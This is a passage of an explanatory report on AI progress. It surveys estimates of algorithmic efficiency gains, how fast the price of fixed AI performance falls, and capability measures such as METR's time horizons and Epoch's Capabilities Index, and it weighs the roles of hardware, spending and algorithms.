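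The equation Ho and colleagues use also assumes that better methods shift the line upward without making it steeper. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the sixfold rate includes gains that developers got only because they were also buying more compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they lacked the data to test it.

### Catching up is faster than leading

A higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability already reached by someone else. It does not measure progress at the frontier, which is how much more capable the best models would become if training compute stayed the same. Catching up is easier, partly because developers can use the leading model to train later ones.

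In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency disappears when the compute used to train BERT is included. Distillation also would not have helped anyone build the first model with BERT's abilities.

Aaron Scher made the catch-up estimate in 2025. For each of about a dozen levels on a combined benchmark score, he found the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. Across the levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

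Critics objected that inefficient models drove the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute for their capability, so almost any competent successor would make progress look rapid. Scher repeated the calculation without those two models. The average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the objection weakens the upper end of the range more than the lower end.

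Scher could not remove a related flaw in the data. Several leading companies do not publish their training compute, so the data may omit an efficient model that was the first to reach some level, and a less efficient one then becomes the starting point. Epoch AI gives an extreme example with two models for which it does have estimates. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold. OpenAI's methods were obviously not improving that fast, and they may already have been better than xAI's when Grok 4 came out.

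Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Even the lower figures don't measure how quickly the best models improve, though they are relevant to how soon other developers can copy those models.

### Data, post-training and reasoning

Estimates that rely on prediction error miss much of what developers have worked on recently. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, material from paid experts and synthetic data written by other models. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more through reinforcement learning and new model designs.

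In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published method for building models and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest method to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

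Together, data and design improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Over six years that is a 15-fold gain, far below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate results. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, combining individual improvements exaggerates the total.

Patel and Han doubt that the 12-fold gain would carry over to large models. A small model can absorb little, so it benefits greatly from seeing only good text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but hurt performance once there was enough compute. Patel and Han also point out that many changes in model design mainly kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

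Steven Byrnes is more sceptical about algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open-source project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years.

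Byrnes guesses that the observed 600-fold reduction combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips more fully. On that split, the gain without hardware is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

The last of his four factors is the kind of performance engineering that sped up the matrix multiplication, and it has the same ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. It is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the larger system reaches only 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but compared with the original system, the company has gained only the extra chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year, and Byrnes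 suspects that such cases inflate this figure.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's review lists a 2023 study in which a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would have. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves 3-fold a year, without explaining how it got the number. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to calculate a trend.

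Reasoning models, which developers train to work through many steps before answering, are the most important recent example of algorithmic progress. On science and mathematics benchmarks, the early ones gained as much as they would have from about 10 times the training compute. But they also use more compute for every answer, which offsets part of the saving in training. Reasoning probably depends on scale as well. Developers train it by rewarding correct answers, which fails if the model almost never finds one, so the method would probably have been useless on GPT-2.

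Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho, who made the guess, admits that it might change from one day to the next. It is hard to accept as a long-run rate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has much the same basic design. Better data and scale dependence can explain part of that factor, but Ho is not sure that they explain all of it.

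A rate of 3- to 6-fold a year is therefore reasonable for leading developers whose training compute also keeps growing. For a developer with fixed compute, the pre-training experiments suggest less than 2-fold a year, which post-training would raise by an unknown amount. The table gives yearly efficiency gains, with published ranges where available.

| Study | Period | Quantity measured | Rate per year | Main weakness |
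| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | compute to match AlexNet at recognising images | 1.7-fold | one task, easy by the end of the period |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | compute to reach a fixed prediction error | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | assumes that efficiency depends only on the date |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | the same, at the compute typical of each year | 2.1-fold | extends small experiments by five powers of ten |
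| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | compute to reach a fixed score on easy benchmarks | 1.6-fold | very small models; no post-training |
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | core learning methods, without the Transformer or Chinchilla | up to about 1.3-fold | rough personal estimate |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | compute to reach a fixed score across many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | depends on which Llama models set the slope |
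| Scher | 2023–2025 | least compute to match an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold | includes distillation; sensitive to inefficient starting points |
| Epoch AI | recent years | all training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | personal judgement, with little data on post-training |

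## How fast does the price of using AI fall?

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, halving every three to five months. By comparison, the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months over the half-century to 2015. Only a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model gets the full saving. Record-setting models have become more expensive to run, and total spending on AI is rising.

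### How researchers track the price

Developers charge by the token, at different rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The price per token alone is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach a score of roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was nearly three times as expensive.

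Researchers therefore choose a benchmark score and find, for each date, the model that reaches it for the least money, counting every token. Moore did something similar in 1965, when he looked for the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a related measure, the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If each attempt costs 1 cent and half of them succeed, a correct answer costs 2 cents on average.

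List prices per token fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Those rates leave out most of the progress, because today's economy models are far more capable than the ones they replaced.

Early studies combined the two approaches by tracking the price per token at a fixed score. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, Stanford's AI Index found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

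### Separating algorithms from chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got lower figures by counting tokens and including many more models. They recovered old prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used on three of the benchmarks that Epoch AI runs: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). After removing every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, they fitted a simple formula:

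log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The logit stretches the scale near the top, so going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a given score.

Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept less profit, or because models need less computation. To remove the effect of profit, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, the researchers then divided the yearly factor of price decline by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in hardware prices, and counted the remainder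 as algorithmic progress.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms (open-weight / hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (all models / open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The two estimates for algorithms are close, but each has a 90% interval from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. "Algorithms" here also includes better training data and distillation. The estimate for competition is even less reliable, because if developers of closed models made faster technical progress than developers of open ones, the method would wrongly count the difference as a fall in profits.

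The result also depends on leaving out models that offered poor value. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware prices did. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as quick responses. Their central estimate for SWE-bench Verified is a 4.7-fold fall, but they had just 13 models on the price frontier, and the data are also consistent with rising prices.

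### Thirteen-fold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimated a larger fall for 2023 to 2026. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists them as GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, FrontierMath, chess puzzles and a set of puzzles based on unfamiliar games. The estimated fall was 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on the game puzzles.

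*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with the GPQA Diamond benchmark. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% after adjusting for guessing (81.25% of answers correct) for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. This 725-fold drop, about 80-fold a year, was much faster than average. The average rate would have produced a 47-fold drop over the same 18 months.

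The table converts these rates into halving times. When a price halves, performance per dollar doubles, so the last column is directly comparable to the two-year doubling time in Moore's law.

| Price | Period | Yearly fall | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed AI score (Roodman) | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Fixed AI score (*The Price of Progress*) | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6–5.2 months |
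| The same, algorithms only | 2024–2025 | about 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 14 months |
| One transistor | half-century to 2015 | 1.6-fold | 17 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 4.7 years |
| Household electricity in the US | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 14 years |

Roodman and Bye say that AI prices fell six times as fast as computing prices, meaning that the logarithm of the yearly factor is six times as large. But their rate for computing is an average over six decades, some of them slow. AI prices fell only about three and a half times as fast as computing prices did from 1985 to 1995, the best decade in Nordhaus's data. The AI data also cover just three years of a young technology, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

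### Where the savings come from

A smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so it is cheaper to run. Developers make small models more capable by distilling larger ones into them, and by training them on more text than would be worthwhile if training were the only cost. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models know about teaching. By June 2025, Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, almost matched the best score of April 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of the price.

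Mixture-of-experts models save computation by passing each token through only a few of their experts. In *The Price of Progress*, ordinary open-weight models were the cheapest for low scores on GPQA Diamond, but they seemed to level off at about 60% correct, and mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest above that. These models were also newer on average, so their design may not fully explain their advantage.

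Shorter numbers and batching (answering many requests together) make each token cheaper on the same chip, but neither can keep producing gains as large as those SemiAnalysis measured. In 2024, the investment firm a16z already doubted that shorter numbers would keep lowering prices quickly.

Caching helps most with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its record each time. If it rereads the whole record at every step, it reads 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Caching stores the results of earlier reading, and cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as ordinary ones, so the reading bill in this example falls by a factor of 7.4.

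Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. That pass takes little longer than generating a single token because the chip reads the weights only once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. If it accepts each token with 80% probability and the small model drafts four at a time, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴). The speedup is smaller when the chip is busy with many users.

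These methods overlap, and nobody has measured how much each contributed to the total fall in prices. *Cost-of-Pass* found that better models mattered more than techniques for getting more out of an existing model, such as asking it several times and taking the most common answer. Those techniques rarely repaid their cost.

### Is it a fair comparison with Moore's law?

Prices can fall without technical progress. If a company charges five times its running costs and competition forces the price down to 1.25 times those costs, the price falls fourfold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Losing Money But Making It Up in Volume?* quotes a report that two leading developers had cut the prices of their newest models by up to half while the cost of building AI kept rising. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus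 vite* (2026) attributes falling token prices partly to freely available Chinese models.

Lower profits probably explain only a small part of the three-year fall in prices. The fourfold cut in the example equals six and a half months of decline at 13-fold a year, and a company cannot repeat it once its profit is gone. Selling below cost could extend the fall, but only as long as investors cover the losses.

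A more serious problem is that developers can train models for the tests. A small model trained on the answers can match a much larger one on a benchmark without being as useful. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or problem text for some tasks. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that in Roodman's data, prices fell more slowly on tests with randomised elements, which are harder to train for. The 7- to 10-fold rate on games may therefore be a better estimate of useful progress than the 13-fold average.

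The price of a performance level also falls faster when the level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches the level (75-fold a year) but 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* found a similar gap between high and low scores on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average over many levels therefore depends heavily on how many of them are new.

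Demand for a given level of AI performance also falls over time. A transistor from 2015 does the same job as one from 1965, but few people still want answers of GPT-3.5's quality. Someone with a fixed task does save money as prices fall. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes a project that needed a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers. This would have cost several thousand dollars in March 2026, but by August a model of the same capability could do it for a little over a hundred. Most users don't switch models that often, partly because they have to check each new one before relying on it.

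### Why the bill keeps rising

*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Both can happen if each improvement takes much more computation. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

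Newer models show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its caching charges by 75%. The premium may not last. Anthropic says its later Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on many tasks. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than Opus 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

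It is less clear how much of AI's progress depends on this extra spending. *The Price of Progress* found that GPQA scores among models on the price frontier improved about half as fast with cost held fixed. But adjusting for cost made no difference for the seven models that set new records, and little difference on the other two benchmarks. Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every three months, even counting only work done below a set fraction of the human cost. Redwood warns that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

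The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the newest training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. Users then pay for the improvement every time they run the model, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI replies that the extra cost is temporary, because a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Both arguments can be right, because each task gets cheaper but customers who always want the hardest tasks done keep paying the initial price.

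Total spending on AI is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the price per token. It rises when token use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in the year to September 2026. Spending would have fallen only if the average price per token had dropped by an even larger factor, and the list prices in Du's data fall by less than half each year.

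Agents add to this growth because they send a model many requests for a single task. The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running an agent-based process to rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

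## Do AI capabilities follow a similar curve, and what drives them?

AI capabilities have risen fairly smoothly on the two measures most often compared to Moore's law, and faster since 2024. One measure has grown exponentially and the other linearly, and neither has a natural unit like the transistor. Better algorithms account for roughly half of the growth in effective compute, higher spending for most of the rest, and hardware that provides more computing power per dollar for only about a tenth. Spending matters more than its share suggests if companies also need more computing power to find better algorithms.

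### Time horizons

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares Moore's law with a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart shows each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that these times put three very different tests on one scale. The easiest has 66 tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest gives experts a full working day. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

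probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and a measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies that a is about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

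METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, since models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

The original paper found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a faster recent trend.

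| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

The new tasks account for part of the faster trend, because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of the newer GPT-5 by 55%. Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as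 much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

METR's test has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models reliably. To fit the upper end of its curve, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The 2026 set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them and estimated how long the others would take.

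| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, a still more capable model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

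METR published a new set of tests in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers stayed exponential, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

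The older tasks were mostly self-contained, with answers that a computer could score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence of AI's effect on real work, because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of human testers is too small and biased. Data from inside AI companies support a milder version of this criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 to 41 times as long.

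Estimates of how fast AI's time horizon is growing hold up better than estimates of its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March, so at those success rates, the horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so reliable performance may be improving more slowly.

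### A straight line in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A benchmark has a large slope s when a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. The equation fixes only the relative positions of models, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

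According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Both trends are linear, which can be consistent with exponential growth in computing because capability on this scale rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in effective compute adds ten points, a developer whose effective compute grows tenfold each year gains ten points a year.

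On such a scale, a change in slope implies a very large change in the underlying growth. If effective compute growing 15-fold a year produced 6 points a year, then 14 points a year would require growth of 15^(14/6), or more than 500-fold a year. No estimate of growth in compute or algorithmic efficiency comes close to that. More likely, the new training methods made each increase in compute worth more points, or the index's scale shifted so that the same improvement in capability counts for more points.

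Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best description of these was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, with time horizons plotted on a logarithmic scale. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use them in reinforcement learning.

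The index and the time horizon also show similar recent rates of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate for the 50% horizon since 2023.

### Capability has no natural unit

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the two charts agree because they are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Calling growth "exponential" is meaningful only on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Transistor counts meet this condition, but nobody knows what it would mean for capability to double.

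The size of a point on the ECI depends on the S-shaped curve it assumes. Other curves fit the benchmark results about equally well and would space the models differently. The time horizon is measured in a real unit, minutes, but Lewis finds that it is roughly an exponential function of the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each extra 6 percentage points doubles the horizon, so a model that improves from 50% to 74% gets a horizon 16 times as long. Lewis suggests this is because the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, steady progress through harder tasks would look exponential when measured in human hours.

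By Lewis's figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that increase of 426 minutes would make one minor update a bigger advance than all of AI's earlier history, which would be odd.

Lewis also doubts the acceleration of 2024. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions, but most of the others require many steps, which makes success more sensitive to small improvements. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%. Scores would therefore have climbed faster once models moved beyond the easy tasks, even if the models improved at a constant rate. The ECI has a similar problem, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls this explanation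 far from conclusive, but it fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML.

The objection is strong against any claim that AI itself is getting exponentially more capable. It is weaker against statements that stay within one scale, such as a forecast of when a model will complete half of METR's 100-hour tasks. It doesn't apply to effective compute, which researchers measure in FLOP, so effective compute is the better quantity to break down by cause.

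### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Training compute grows 5-fold a year because spending grows 3.5-fold and computation per dollar grows 1.43-fold. Algorithmic efficiency also grows roughly 3-fold a year if researchers hold prediction error fixed, or 6-fold if they hold benchmark scores fixed. Multiplying the growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute, which is 15-fold or 30-fold a year. On a log scale, hardware accounts for 13% of the 15-fold growth (log 1.43 / log 15).

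| Source of growth in effective compute | If algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value per dollar of hardware | 13% | 10% |
| Spending | 46% | 37% |
| Algorithms | 41% | 53% |

The share of AI progress that comes from algorithms is the least certain. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic gains across all of training runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which would put that share between 30% and 71%. Hardware, the part that most resembles Moore's law, contributes the least throughout that range, at under a sixth.

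This calculation assumes that compute and algorithms contribute separately and that their contributions multiply. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, some of the gain credited to algorithms would not exist without the spending on compute. The calculation also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, although much of reasoning models' advantage comes from longer answers. Finally, it divides growth in effective compute between the two, so the same shares apply to ECI points only if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

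### Do outsiders overestimate compute?

Epoch AI's dashboard describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disagrees. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

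Such errors matter because researchers estimate algorithmic progress by working out how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the better results, then dividing by the growth in actual compute. Suppose effective compute grew 30-fold in a year. If outsiders think training compute grew 5-fold, they will attribute a 6-fold improvement to algorithms. If training compute actually grew 2.5-fold, algorithms improved 12-fold, and their share of the growth rises from 53% to 73%. An error of the same proportion every year would cancel out, because the calculation uses only growth. But leading companies have published much less about their training since early 2025, so the overestimates may well have increased.

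Kaplan's figure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger training runs drive all progress. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least five times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models. If a Claude model is better than Grok 4 but was trained on less compute, the whole improvement comes from algorithms, including data and post-training. But this compares models from two different companies, and the compute for a final training run excludes the experiments that led to it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

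METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI's help with research. This supports Kaplan's view of the recent acceleration, but it doesn't settle how much compute contributed to the progress already under way. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

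Google DeepMind gave a different explanation for one of its models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. The two accounts are compatible because Kaplan was describing several years of progress, mostly from one company's viewpoint, while Google DeepMind was explaining a single result at another. One company may improve its models by finding better methods while another does so by using more chips.

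### If algorithms depend on compute

Dividing growth between compute and algorithms also hides a possible link, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build a model around this link. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C:

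Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency grows faster with more experimental compute E, and more slowly as A rises and the easy ideas run out:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A grows at a constant rate, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. Algorithms then improve steadily only because experimental compute keeps growing, much as the chip industry needed ever more research to keep doubling transistor density.

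Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow together, and that the horizon rises with effective compute raised to a fixed power γ. The result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. A slowdown from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, which is half as fast on a log scale, would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months. If human researchers also contribute and companies keep hiring at the same pace, growth in the horizon falls by about 45% rather than half.

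To test the fixed power, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained with nearly the same methods throughout. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line. The power, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. The line flattened for the largest models, partly because Meta had not trained them on more data. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive. Their results imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold.

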